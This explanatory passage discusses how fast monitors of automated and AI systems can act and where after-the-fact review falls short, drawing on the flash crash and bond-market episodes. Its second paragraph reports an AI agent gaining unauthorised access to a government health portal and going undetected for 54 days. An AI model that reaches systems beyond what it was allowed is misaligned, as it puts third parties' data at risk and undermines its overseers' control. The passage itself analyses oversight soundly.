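A monitor that has to wait for a person is only as fast as that person. One that can stop a job by itself will sometimes stop useful work because of a false alarm. That is probably acceptable for a research run, since staff can restart it later. It would be much harder to accept in a hospital or a power grid, where an unnecessary shutdown could be dangerous. Automatic responses can also trigger each other, as those of the selling program and the high-frequency traders may have done in 2010.

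Investigators who review records afterwards can spend as long as they like on a single second of activity, much as Hutter's outsiders could at first replay a recording in slow motion. This works best when people can undo the damage, as when exchanges cancelled some of the trades from the flash crash later the same day.

But a review may come too late. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australian officials said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data, but if it had, no review could have made that data private again. A review may also fail to explain what happened. US government bond prices swung sharply on 15 October 2014, and the official investigation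 found no single clear cause, as *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* recounts.

Finally, most actions still have to wait for people or physical processes, and each wait gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. This protection is weakest for actions that happen entirely on computers, such as trades, payments and changes to software. It also helps individuals more than institutions. If a company's machines needed three months to build each new factory, the neighbours would have plenty of time to notice the first one, but a regulator that took five months to report on it would not finish before the second one opened.
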